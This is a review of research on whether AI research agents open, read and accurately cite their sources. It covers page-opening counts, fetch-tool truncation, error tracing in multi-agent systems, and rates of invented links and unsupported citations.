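The quotation-error rate is the best human baseline for citation support because both are measured by checking whether the cited source supports the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a set of unsolved biomedical questions for agents, similarly grades citations as supporting the claim, partly supporting it or pointing to the wrong paper. As a rough standard, an agent matches published medical authors if about 8 percent of its citations don't support the claim at all.

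Human and agent error rates are comparable only if errors are counted the same way. The 8 percent is a share of quotations, not of references. Jergas and Baethge's 2015 review left out references too garbled to trace, so an agent's invented references need a separate count. The overall rate of 16.9 percent includes some studies that count secondary quotations as errors, such as citing a review for a finding it took from another paper. An LLM judge would normally accept these because the review does contain the claim. Most of the human figures also come from peer-reviewed articles, whereas an agent's report is closer to a first draft.

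The misprint estimate is not comparable with the figure for Luna in the study by Singha Roy and colleagues described earlier. Simkin and Roychowdhury estimated that about 20 percent of citers had read the paper they cited, and Luna had opened 19 percent of the documents it cited, but the similarity is a coincidence. Luna's figure is a direct count of the pages it opened during its research. The human figure is inferred from page numbers in citations of famous papers, and a person may have read a paper years before citing it. An agent can also copy a web address perfectly without opening the page, so correct references are even weaker evidence of reading for an agent than for a person.

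The survey results are shares of people who did something at least once in three years. One model can write thousands of reports in that time, so almost any agent would fail by this standard. The interviews with journalists don't provide an error rate. Neither does the study of the opioid letter, which researchers chose because so many people had misused it, but the study's method would work on agents. One could ask agents about the letter and count how many of their reports mention that the patients were in hospital.

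The human baseline is also getting harder to measure. The quotations in the 2025 review date from 1984 to 2022, and Baethge and Jergas suspect that theirs may be one of the last estimates largely unaffected by AI. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), an audit of 111 million references, found that references invented by language models are now entering the scientific literature in large numbers. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) describes one invented reference that appeared in 16 independent papers. Such repeated errors weaken the misprint method, because a model can give the same false reference to many authors who have never seen one another's work.

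## Do research agents open the documents they find?

Research agents usually cite pages without opening them. The most detailed count so far covers six systems whose page openings outsiders can see. On every set of questions, five of the six opened at most 30 percent of the pages they cited. A separate experiment, in which an agent had to find a particular paper, suggests that agents often miss the right document even after a search lists it.

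### From search results to citations

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how chatbots search the web. It covers 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, with logs of the queries, search results and citations. These are ordinary chats rather than long research reports, and ChatGPT searched the web in only about 6 percent of its turns. The researchers also gave the same 1,000 prompts to one model from each company. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825, so the choice of model can determine whether an answer draws on any web sources.

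In the donated conversations, the chatbots cited only a small part of what their searches listed.

| Platform | Average pages listed per prompt | Share of listed pages cited |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 43 | 13% |
| Claude | 17 | 20% |
| Grok | 41 | 2% |
| DeepSeek | 14 | 34% |

About 95 percent or more of the cited addresses had appeared in the search results. Uncited results may also have influenced the answers. When Amani and colleagues compared claims with the text of the listed pages, they found that 14 to 53 percent of the claims by ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were supported only by pages the answer didn't cite. This is weak evidence of influence, because many pages repeat the same facts and the model may never have received the supporting passage. The study also doesn't count how often the models opened pages.

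Peec, a company that sells marketing tools for AI search, claims that ChatGPT's Deep Research agent "reads far more pages than it cites", based on recordings of about 200 sessions. In one session, the agent decided not to cite a site it had looked at and wrote that it would "rely on general knowledge, as no citation is required here". Peec's summary gives no counts to support the claim, and the company has a commercial interest because its customers pay for advice on getting cited. Peec's *how deep research reads your site* adds that the agent decides whether to open a page based on a snippet of at most about 285 characters.

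Academic counts don't settle whether agents open the documents they cite. *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (2026) reports that an agent built on GPT-4.1-mini, a much older model, visited an average of about 110 addresses per report and cited about 20. But the agent made only five or six searches per report, or about 20 addresses per search, so "visited" may only mean that a search returned the page. *LongSearchEval* (2026) counts opened pages separately. The 16 models it tested opened between 8 and 18 different pages per run on average, and their final answers contained between 7 and 14 web addresses. These models clearly do open pages, but an agent that opened ten pages and cited ten others would produce similar totals.

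### How many cited pages do agents open?

Answering this requires matching each cited page with the trace, which Singha Roy and colleagues did for systems from 2026 on four sets of research questions. The figure for Luna given earlier comes from one of these sets, and the table shows the totals for all four.

| System | Pages cited | Of these, opened | Share opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| QUEST | 594 | 341 | 57% |
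| GPT Sol 5.6 | 1,574 | 395 | 25% |
| GPT Luna 5.6 | 1,233 | 173 | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3,303 | 67 | 2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3,060 | 36 | 1% |
| DR Tulu | 2,120 | 5 | 0.2% |

QUEST and DR Tulu are open research agents, and the other four are commercial models with web search tools. The researchers also tested Gemini Deep Research, but Google returns only the final report and its links, so only Google could make this count for it.

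Individual reports vary widely around these averages. On the set used for the earlier figure, Luna opened none of its cited pages in 45 of 65 reports and nearly five per report in the other 20. Sonnet 5 opened none in 44 of 65. QUEST's share ranged from 29 to 74 percent depending on the questions.

Because Anthropic's search results are encrypted, the Claude figures cover only pages the model fetched in full. If a search already returns much of each page's text, Claude has little reason to fetch the page, and the 2 percent figure would greatly understate how much it reads. QUEST's figure overstates how much the agent reads, because a second model reads each page and gives the agent only an extract.

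Page openings are easy to undercount even in the OpenAI traces, because some are recorded inside the results of other calls. A script that counted only the actions labelled as openings would miss about three quarters of all page openings and make the agents look much less thorough than they are.

Sharma and Suchdev (2026), in *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, found the same pattern for Sonnet 5. They asked it 18 times to compare Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses. It cited 391 sources a total of 961 times but never fetched a page, although it had a fetch tool in every run. On the same task, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra opened official documents and searched for particular terms inside them in 16 of its 18 runs. Nine documents, mostly the companies' own filings, received 94 percent of its citations.

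For a question about a company's finances, those filings are primary sources, so this is the best example here of an agent going to the original. It is also an unusually easy case, because large American companies are well known to publish annual reports, and most research questions don't have such an obvious place to look. Sharma and Suchdev tested only this one task, and they caution that the two agents differed in their tools and settings as well as their models.

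Both studies used models through developer interfaces, so the "deep research" products may behave differently. Singha Roy and colleagues told the commercial models to base every factual claim on the sources they retrieved but did not tell them to open pages, so a stricter prompt might raise the numbers.

The researchers also tested whether access to the full documents would make the reports more accurate. They gave Luna and Sonnet 5 the complete text of the documents each had cited and had them write the reports again without web search. The share of main claims that materially overstated the evidence fell only from 29 to 23 percent for Luna and from 61 to 51 percent for Sonnet 5. When the researchers also told the models to match each conclusion to its evidence, the shares dropped to 12 percent for Luna and 25 percent for Sonnet 5. Instructions without the documents helped much less, so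 the models apparently needed both the text and a prompt to look for qualifications in it.

### When the right paper is on the list

The counts above can't show whether an agent overlooked a better source, because a research report has no single correct source. Li and Zhao's paper-finding test has 540 questions, each with one correct paper. The agent could search the titles and abstracts of 3.16 million papers and the full text of 7,703. It opened a paper by searching for passages inside it.

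Li and Zhao compared five search policies. In the first four, the agent used the whole question as its query, wrote short keyword queries, split the question into parts, or revised its queries after assessing the results. The fifth, "read-first", added a rule about opening papers to the keyword policy. Li and Zhao recorded the search results and the agent's calls during each run, then sorted the wrong answers by how far the agent had got with the right paper.

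| Policy | Right paper listed | Correct answer | Wrong, never listed | Wrong, listed but not opened | Wrong, opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole question | 207 | 96 | 333 | 67 | 44 |
| Keywords | 476 | 133 | 64 | 277 | 66 |
| Split question | 473 | 138 | 67 | 277 | 58 |
| Revised queries | 472 | 122 | 68 | 282 | 68 |
| Read-first | 477 | 133 | 62 | 273 | 71 |

One read-first run crashed without leaving a trace, so that row adds up to 539.

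Keyword search listed the right paper for 269 more questions than whole-question search did. The agent did not open most of these newly listed papers, and it answered only 37 more questions correctly.

With keyword search, the agent opened the right paper on 191 questions and answered 125 of them (65 percent) correctly. The other 8 of its 133 correct answers came from the 285 questions where the paper appeared in the results but the agent never opened it, a success rate of 3 percent.

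This suggests that the weak step is choosing what to open. The search listed the right paper for 88 percent of the questions, and the agent usually got the answer once it opened that paper, but it opened only 40 percent of the right papers listed. However, the contrast between 65 and 3 percent exaggerates the benefit of opening. The agent presumably opened papers that already looked promising, and it may sometimes have opened one just to confirm an answer it had already settled on. If it had opened the other 285, its success rate on them would probably have been lower than 65 percent.

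The agent opened the right paper more often when it appeared near the top of the results, but still missed it in nearly half of those cases. The paper first appeared among the top five results for 175 questions, and the agent never opened it for 83 of them. When it first appeared below rank 50, the agent never opened it in 48 of 61 cases.

The agent usually had time to open the right paper after it appeared in the results. It had seen the paper by its third turn on 335 of the 476 questions, and the median run continued for another 13 actions after the paper first appeared. But of the 277 failed runs in which the paper was listed but never opened, 167 ended because the agent reached a limit on turns or text. Long lists of results take up space that the agent could use for reading, so some of these failures may be partly due to how the agent used its limited space and turns, as well as to poor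 choices about what to open.

### Forcing the agent to open something

The read-first rule was meant to fix this. After each search, the agent had to try to open a paper before searching again or answering, as long as the latest list still contained one it hadn't tried. The agent could satisfy the rule with any paper it chose, but if it tried to skip this step, the program opened the highest-ranked untried paper and searched inside it using the original question.

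The agent made 27.4 percent more calls inside papers than it did with keyword search alone. The number of questions on which it opened the right paper rose only from 191 to 199, and it answered 133 questions correctly both times. Sixty answers changed from wrong to right, and another 60 changed from right to wrong.

The extra calls mostly went to the wrong papers. The program forced 1,720 calls, which reached the right paper on only 22 questions. On ten of those questions, the agent also opened the paper by its own choice, so the rule added 12. About one in 78 forced calls reached the right paper, compared with one in nine of the calls the agent chose. A single search could return as many as 200 papers, and the top untried one was rarely the right one.

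The rule also had drawbacks. The agent made about 600 fewer voluntary calls than it had with keyword search, so the forced calls partly replaced better ones. Each forced call used a turn, and 66 runs hit the turn limit, up from 36.

Under the read-first rule, 60 answers improved and 60 got worse compared with keyword search, but these changes may be mostly random variation between runs. Li and Zhao ran each policy only once, and two other policies changed about as many answers: splitting the question changed 119, and revising the queries changed 117. The experiment also doesn't show that reading is useless, because the rule hardly changed how often the agent opened the right paper. A fairer test would force the agent to open papers selected by a better ranking.

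The study has other limits. It counted any attempted call to open a paper as an opening, although whenever the agent opened the right paper, at least one call returned some text from it. Nobody checked whether that text was enough to answer the question. Half of the papers in the full-text collection were correct answers in the wider benchmark, which probably made those answers easier to find than in an ordinary library. Li and Zhao requested the same model, Luna, for every run but couldn't confirm that the service used the same version throughout.

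An agent that gives the wrong paper as its answer may still have read that paper carefully. These results show how agents miss sources, but they can't be used to estimate how many of the sources in a report went unread.

### Missing a document or skipping it

A similar study attributed most errors to search. Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, gave 830 difficult questions to six agents built on open-weight models. The agents searched a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. People had marked which documents were sufficient to answer each question. On average, the agents made 20 to 32 searches per question and opened 1.2 to 3.8 documents. For five of the six agents, most errors (52 to 64 percent) came on questions where the agent never found a sufficient document. In Li and Zhao's study, only 16 percent of the errors with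 keyword search were of this kind.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the length of the lists. Liu and Zhu's search tool returned five results at a time, while Li and Zhao's could return 200. A paper at rank 150 would count as listed in Li and Zhao's study but as never found in Liu and Zhu's. With keyword search, the right paper first appeared in the top five for only 175 of Li and Zhao's 540 questions, so with a shorter list the agent would never have seen many of the papers it left unopened.

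Liu and Zhu also gave their agents longer snippets, up to 512 tokens (about 2,000 characters). A snippet that long can contain the whole answer, and then opening the document adds little.

Agents may open more pages when search snippets contain less information. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test with nine-word snippets, in which the first page of results included some documents supporting the right answer and others supporting a wrong one. Luna opened a document with the right answer in 198 of 200 runs. On a different task, where the typical snippet had 585 characters, Luna opened only 14 percent of the pages it cited. The tasks are too different for a proper comparison, but it would make sense for a model to open a page when it can't learn much from the snippet.

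Models differed in how often they chose the wrong answer after opening the right document. Claude Opus 5 opened it in only 58 of 200 runs and never chose the wrong answer in those, but it chose the wrong answer in 43 percent of the other 142. Luna chose the wrong answer in 41 percent of the runs in which it opened the right document.

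## How much of a document reaches the model that writes the report?

When an agent opens a page, the model that writes the report often receives only part of it. The fetch may return an error message or an almost empty page, and many tools cut long pages short. In other systems, a second model reads the page and passes on a summary. So far, small experiments suggest that models cite more accurately when they see the relevant text itself, and that summaries covering several documents contain many mistakes.

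### What a fetch brings back

Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, measured how often a fetched page contains its main content. A simple program requested 4,795 pages cited in ExpertQA, a collection of claims that experts had checked. Of these requests, 52 percent returned the web's standard success code, but 23 percent of those responses lacked the main content. The program therefore retrieved the main content of about 40 percent of the pages. Websites refused access to another 26 percent, and the rest were mostly dead links and other failures.

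Some requests succeeded but didn't return the document's text because the page loads it with JavaScript, code that runs in the reader's browser. Others returned a test that asks visitors to prove they are human. Four hosts produced two thirds of these tests and block pages. Three of the four (MDPI, BioMed Central and Springer) are scientific publishers, so the problem affects primary sources in particular. ExpertQA dates from 2023, and a search today would probably list fewer dead links. Loading pages in a real browser recovers some of the missing text, but in Zhang's test it took about 12 times as long.

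Google's page-reading tool does not support paywalled pages or pages that require a login, according to the company's guide, *URL context*. An agent using it can therefore get only the abstract of many journal articles.

Commercial tools also lose text from pages they fetch successfully. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, planted secret codes in test pages and asked GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3 to repeat them. The models could not have guessed the codes, so a correct answer showed that the text had reached the model.

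| Test page | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTML, plain text, JSON or PDF | Read | Read | Read |
| Markdown, XML, CSV or Word | Rejected | Read | Read |
| Text inserted by JavaScript | Not read | Not read | Not read |
| Pages of 1 to 2 megabytes | Read throughout | Read throughout | First half megabyte only |

All three services downloaded every file, including those they then rejected or cut short, so a website's log can't show whether the text reached the model. OpenAI's tool rejected files because of a label that the website attaches to them, reading a page labelled as plain text but rejecting the identical page labelled as Markdown.

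OpenAI's service found the codes even in the longest pages, although the amount of text it charged for stopped growing with page size. Its tool may therefore select passages that match the question. That would work well for finding a code the user asks about, but less well for finding a qualification the user didn't think to ask about.

The text can also be out of date. After Chen and colleagues changed a page, Claude and Grok kept answering from the old version for a day or more. OpenAI's service fetched the page again after about half an hour, but about 60 percent of its answers after doing so were still outdated. Such a delay could matter when a journal corrects or retracts a paper.

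PDFs, the usual format for research papers, sometimes fail to load. The small PDFs in the test above all loaded, but *Key Findings for Gemini's URL Context Tool, Raw*, a developer's notes from March 2026, reports that an older Gemini model failed to load a valid public PDF on every run. Anthropic's fetch tool extracts text from PDFs automatically, but Anthropic warns that the tool returns an error if the file would exceed the page or size limits.

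### Length limits

Anthropic's fetch tool lets developers set a maximum number of tokens per page and cuts off the rest. *Key Findings for Claude’s Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted* describes a test with a limit of 5,000 tokens. Claude reported that the text it received ended inside the page's navigation menu, before the article began.

Open-source systems have similar limits. Of two research systems that Hirsch and colleagues examined, MS-Agent cuts pages at 50,000 characters before summarising them, and TrajectoryKit cuts them at 200,000. Fifty thousand characters is roughly 8,000 words, which is enough for most journal articles but not for a book or a long court ruling. *mimeo* (2026), a pipeline that turns experts' published work into instructions for agents, also has a 50,000-character limit and can cut a book short "without warning". If its search excerpts add up to more than 2,000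 characters, it doesn't fetch the page.

It is easy to add a warning that the model has received only part of a document. When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, opens a text file that exceeds the tool's standard token limit, the model receives the first part with a notice of how much it got and how to read more.

### When another model reads the page

Claude Code handles web pages differently from files. According to Anthropic, Claude does not see the full text of most pages. Instead, Claude submits a question, and a second model call processes the page and returns an answer. Claude's reply can therefore omit anything on the page that the question didn't cover. By default, Claude Code's built-in page-reading agent uses a model from Haiku, Anthropic's smallest model line.

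In the heart drug example, the agent might ask whether the drug reduced deaths and hospital admissions. The reading model could correctly answer that the drug cut the two combined by 30 percent, and the writing model would not receive the fact that deaths alone hardly changed. The trace would still show a successful page opening and an accurate summary.

Some systems keep more of the original wording than others. *SimpleSearch-VL* (2026) has its model condense each page to at most five sentences. *Search More, Think Less* (2026) prompts its model to return verbatim or lightly edited excerpts as well as a summary, so a qualification missing from the summary may still reach the model that writes the report.

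The writing model may not be told what kind of text it has received. *Fetch-then-Explore* (2026) describes a page-visiting tool that has "snippet", "summary" and "full" modes and can be used without telling the calling model which one is active. The page-summarising tool in *Traverse* (2026) can switch to a backup method when the first one fails, and the answering model isn't told about the switch.

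The model can also lose text after receiving it. A long run fills the context window, so some systems shorten or summarise the agent's earlier steps. The model may then write from a summary of a page it once received in full. Hirsch and colleagues mention this as one way errors enter a report, but they did not measure it separately. Other systems store pages outside the context window and let the model look up what it needs. *Web$hell* (2026) works this way, and in one of its settings, 9.5 percent of the needed information was in the store but had not reached the agent.

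### Showing a model more of each source

In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) tested whether a model cites better when it sees more text. The model was a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, small enough to run on a laptop. Each of the 63 tasks came from a recent paper on machine learning or language technology. The model received the paper's title and abstract as a research question and had to write a brief with citations. Sources counted as correct if they appeared in the paper's reference list, which had about 18 entries on average.

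In half of the runs, Chaganti gave the model the right papers. In the other half, the model used what a search retrieved from a collection of 1,062 documents that included all the right papers. The model saw only the first 400, 800, 1,200 or 1,500 characters of each source. A second model then judged whether each cited source supported its claim.

| Characters shown per source | Support, retrieved papers | Support, right papers | Trustworthy coverage, retrieved papers | Trustworthy coverage, right papers |
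|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.446 | 0.367 | 0.179 | 0.225 |
| 800 | 0.554 | 0.513 | 0.216 | 0.309 |
| 1,200 | 0.572 | 0.524 | 0.219 | 0.301 |
| 1,500 | 0.581 | 0.580 | 0.222 | 0.328 |

The support score rose from 0.45 to 0.58 with the retrieved papers and from 0.37 to 0.58 with the right ones. Most of the gain came from the first 400 extra characters. At 1,500 characters, the model supported its claims equally well with either set, so a high support score doesn't show that an agent found the right sources.

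*Trustworthy coverage* combines support with the share of the right papers that the brief cites:

trustworthy coverage = (supported claims ÷ cited claims) × (right papers cited ÷ all right papers)

When the model received 400 characters of each retrieved paper, 44.6 percent of its cited claims had support, and it cited 40.3 percent of the right papers. The product of these two figures is 0.180. The table has 0.179, presumably because Chaganti calculated the score for each task and then averaged the scores.

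Showing the model more text hardly changed the second factor, the share of the right papers it cited. The search found 43.2 percent of the right papers and the model cited more than 90 percent of those, or about 40 percent overall at every text length. Even if every claim had been supported, trustworthy coverage with the retrieved papers could not have been much above 0.40. A better search would raise that limit, but the model cited only about 60 percent of the right papers even when Chaganti supplied them.

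Repairing the brief did not help much either. In a separate test with shorter briefs, removing unsupported claims raised support from 0.44 to 0.69, but it also lowered the share of right papers cited from 0.39 to 0.27, so trustworthy coverage rose only from 0.17 to 0.18.

A title and abstract take up roughly 1,500 characters, so the experiment mostly compares seeing the start of an abstract with seeing all of it. It doesn't show what happens when a model reads the results section. Longer extracts also reached further into each paper, so the gain may come from the position of the extra text as well as its length. A second judge model confirmed the increase, but the two judges agreed on only 75 percent of claims, and nobody checked either against human readers. Larger models would probably support more of their claims at every extract length.

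### When more text makes citations worse

An earlier result seems to contradict this one. *WebCiteS* (2024) is a dataset of about 7,000 summaries of Chinese web search results, with citations. Its sources come either as snippets, totaling about 1,000 characters per question, or as full content, totaling about 4,000. Chaganti reports that full content lowered citation quality in that study because the extra raw text made it harder to match claims to sources.

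Both results can hold because the two studies selected their short texts differently. Search engines normally pick snippets that match the query, so the models in the WebCiteS test probably already had the most useful passages, and the full pages added a lot of irrelevant text, which can hurt performance. Chaganti's short extracts were the first 400 characters of each paper, which often end before the abstract gets to the findings, so longer text can help by supplying them. This explanation is untested, and the two studies also used different languages, models and measures.

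It does fit Singha Roy and colleagues' earlier finding that supplying complete documents alone made reports only slightly more accurate. A fetch tool probably works best if it returns the relevant passage along with the definitions and qualifications that affect its meaning, as the historians' rule of context requires.

### Systems of several agents

In some research systems, text passes through several models before it reaches the one that writes the report. Hirsch and colleagues studied three open-source systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In each system, searchers condense web pages into excerpts or summaries, researchers write notes, and an *orchestrator* directs the other agents and assembles the final report. AI-Q also has a planner that outlines the report, and MS-Agent has a reporter that drafts it one chapter at a time.

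The study tests each agent against the material that agent received. It assumes that this material is correct, so that an agent doesn't get the blame for a mistake it inherited. For each sentence, an LLM judge goes through five steps:

1. The judge copies out every passage in the agent's inputs that supports the sentence. If the passages do not fully support it, the sentence is a "hallucination".
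2. The judge works out which citations belong to each passage.
3. The judge sets aside the passages without citations. If the remaining ones no longer support the sentence, the error is "uncited input reliance".
4. The judge looks for citations on the sentence itself. If there are none, the error is "uncited output".
5. The judge keeps only passages whose citations all appear on the sentence. If these no longer support it, the sentence has "insufficient citations". Otherwise it passes.

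The test for excerpts copied from a single page is simpler and checks only whether the page supports the excerpt. An excerpt can fail if it leaves out context that changes its meaning.

The study applied these tests to reports on 20 questions, sampling up to ten sentences from each type of agent per question. The table gives the percentage of sampled sentences with mistakes.

| Agent | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
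|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, excerpts from one page | 3.8 | 6.4 | Not tested |
| Searcher, summaries of one page | None | 0.9 | 14.9 |
| Searcher, summaries of several pages | 62.0 | None | None |
| Researcher | 70.8 | 46.6 | 50.0 |
| Reporter | None | 61.6 | None |
| Orchestrator | 30.9 | 16.8 | 92.5 |

AI-Q's excerpts were far more reliable than its summaries, even allowing for the easier test. But MS-Agent's summaries of single pages had the lowest mistake rate of all, so combining several pages seems to be harder. The choice of model also matters, because TrajectoryKit's single-page summaries, written by the small open model gpt-oss-20b, had many more mistakes than MS-Agent's. Most of the models in the study are now out of date, so current systems may do better. The test also checks only what a summary contains, so it doesn't catch one that leaves out an important number.

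Hirsch and colleagues then took sentences in the final reports whose citations were missing or inadequate and traced each one backwards until they found an agent that had failed its own test. In AI-Q, 84.7 percent of these errors were traced to the orchestrator and 14.8 percent to a researcher agent, although the researcher agents made mistakes more than twice as often. This is partly because many of their sentences never reach the final report, and partly because the tracing stops at the first failure it finds, so an orchestrator's mistake can hide an earlier one in the same sentence. About 70 percent of the errors traced to the orchestrator were citation problems, and the rest were hallucinations.

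One of AI-Q's errors passed through all three kinds of agent. The search service summarised several articles about a new US Space Force office and added a commitment to share tracking data that none of the articles contained. A researcher repeated the commitment and attached the URLs of real articles, and the orchestrator included it in the report with those citations.

In another report, the orchestrator cited a study of what Japanese consumers would pay for safer food and added details that were missing from its notes. Some of those details appear on the cited page, so they may have come from the model's training. A reader who checked them against the page would reasonably assume that the orchestrator had found them there.

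The LLM judge was slightly less reliable than a human. On the 50 sentences described earlier, its agreement with people was 0.62 by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, compared with 0.71 between two human annotators. For 75 percent of the relevant sentences, the judge picked the same supporting passages as people did. This is good enough to trust the contrast between 3.8 and 62.0 percent, but not a difference of a few points. All 50 sentences came from AI-Q, so the figures for the other two systems are less certain.

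### Two repairs

Hirsch and colleagues tried two simple changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. In the first, they replaced the researchers' notes with raw excerpts from the pages those notes cited. In the second, they kept the notes and told the orchestrator not to use uncited information.

| Version of AI-Q | Sentences their citations support | Relevant citations | Report quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
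| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Excerpts instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
| Instruction to avoid uncited information | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

Both changes raised the share of supported sentences by about 5 percentage points without noticeably affecting report quality. The instruction reduced uncited sentences from 48 to 13 percent of the orchestrator's errors, but citation problems overall fell only from 70 to 60 percent of its errors.

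The first change is more relevant to reading because it gives the orchestrator the text of the pages instead of another model's account of them. It also affected citation relevance the most. But with 50 questions, the support figures have standard errors of 3 to 4 percentage points, so the true gains could be much smaller or larger than 5 points.

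## Do the cited pages say what the report claims?

Measuring citation support requires only the report and the pages it cites, so researchers can test commercial products whose traces they can't see. The tests range from checking that a cited page exists to checking that it supports every detail of a claim.

### Invented and dead links

A broken link can mean that the page has disappeared or that the model made up the address. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch distinguished these cases using the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. A program requested each cited address and, if the request failed, looked for a saved copy in the archive. The link counted as dead if there was a copy and as invented if there wasn't.

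| Agent | Links checked | Dead | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 5.2% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 6.6% | 3.5% |

Both agents date from 2025, and newer models have since replaced them. Four older OpenAI models with web search gave about 300 to 400 links each. None of these were dead links, meaning addresses that used to work, so every link that failed counted as invented. A few dead links are a good sign, because a model that copies addresses from real search results will sometimes copy an outdated one.

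Rao and colleagues describe their rates of invention as lower bounds, but the true rates could also be lower, because the archive is incomplete and a real page it never saved would count as invented.

Broken links are fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for checking links and had them answer 435 questions. The share of links that failed fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 0.6 percent figure is uncertain because the paper also classes 1.8 percent of GPT-5.1's final links as probably invented. The tool could not classify another 10 to 20 percent of links, mostly because of paywalls, timeouts and sites that block bots. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the tool but kept proposing addresses that had already failed, for up to 14 rounds.

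These models are also out of date, but a newer agent could use the same kind of tool. The tool only checks that a page exists, so a model could replace an invented link with a working one without reading the page.

### From working links to supported facts

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) checked citations from 14 models in three ways: whether each link works, whether the page is on the same topic as the claim, and whether it supports the facts in the claim. An LLM judge made the last two checks. The table shows seven of the 14 models.

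| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Links worked more than 94 percent of the time for 12 of the 14 models. All 11 commercial models scored above 80 percent for citing pages on the right topic, but between 39 and 77 percent for factual support. Someone who checks a report by clicking a few links will therefore usually find working pages on the right topic, but that is weak evidence that the claims are accurate.

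The judge marked a claim "unsupported" if the page contradicted it, if the facts were missing from the page, or if the judge was uncertain. Onweller and colleagues don't report how many claims were unsupported for each reason. The share of questions for which a model produced a cited report is always a multiple of one thirtieth, such as 83.3 or 96.7 percent, so each model probably answered about 30 questions rather than the 130 the paper describes.

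### Does more searching make citations worse?

Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls that two models could make. Factual support fell as the limit rose.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

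They attribute this to "information overload," meaning that a model with more sources in its context is more likely to mix them up. This is plausible, but several features of the scoring could produce the same decline.

The program's rule for deciding which sentences a citation covers could lower the support scores. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to all the uncited sentences before it. Suppose an agent writes four sentences about the heart drug and puts one citation after the last, which gives the number of deaths. If the cited paper supports only that sentence, the passage scores 25 percent for support, even if the citation was meant only for that sentence. All four would still pass the topic test because they are about the same drug as the paper. Reports based on more searching may contain more uncited commentary, which would lower support while leaving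 topic scores high. The scores show this pattern, with topic at 92 percent or more at every limit.

The program also scores each sentence-citation pair separately. If a sentence compares two trials and cites both papers, neither paper alone supports the whole sentence, so both pairs can fail. An agent that has found more sources can write more sentences of this kind.

The judge may also have seen too little of each page. When it judged whether a page was on topic, it received only the first 5,000 characters, roughly 800 words. Onweller and colleagues give no limit for the factual test. If the same limit applied, the judge would have marked a number from a table deep inside a paper as missing. An agent that searched more thoroughly might cite more such numbers.

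A weaker explanation is that pages changed between the agent's visit and the judge's. Such changes would lower the scores at every limit about equally, unless the longer runs took place much earlier than the judging.

The first row may also rest on very few citations. Onweller and colleagues don't give sample sizes for this experiment, but 78.6 percent could be 11 out of 14, and 80.0 percent could be four out of five. Most of GPT-5.4's decline happened between 2 and 10 calls and between 100 and 150. It lost only about nine points between 10 and 100 calls, which would be strange if each additional source made the model a little more confused.

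The decline may well be partly real, especially for Claude, whose scores fall more steadily. Researchers could check this by scoring the same reports again, applying each citation only to its own sentence and giving the judge the full page. Newer models have replaced both models, so the size of any effect today is unknown.

### Citations and support as two tables

A cited page may not support a claim even when another page in the report's source list does. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) detects this by comparing every statement with every listed source. It builds two matrices, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source. The citation matrix marks which sources each statement cites, and the factual support matrix marks which sources support it, according to an LLM judge.

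The table below combines the two for an invented report on the heart drug.

| Statement | News story | Abstract page | Full paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths and hospital admissions together fell by 30 percent | Neither | Supports | Cited and supports |
| Deaths alone hardly changed | Neither | Cited | Supports |
| Patients take the pill once a day | Cited and supports | Neither | Supports |
| The drug goes on sale next year | Cited | Neither | Neither |

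*Citation accuracy* is the share of citations whose source supports the statement, here two out of four, or 50 percent. *Citation thoroughness* is the share of all supporting statement-source pairs that the report cites, here two out of five, or 40 percent. One in four statements is unsupported, because no source supports the last one. The second statement counts as supported despite its bad citation, because the full paper backs it.

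Thoroughness is an odd goal, because a report could raise its score by citing five pages that all repeat the same fact. It is more useful to separate bad citations, which can come from matching a statement to the wrong source, from unsupported statements, which nothing in the source list backs.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues ran 303 questions through public systems in August 2025.

| System | Citation accuracy | Relevant statements with no supporting source |
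|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| You.com Deep Research | 72.3% | 74.6% |
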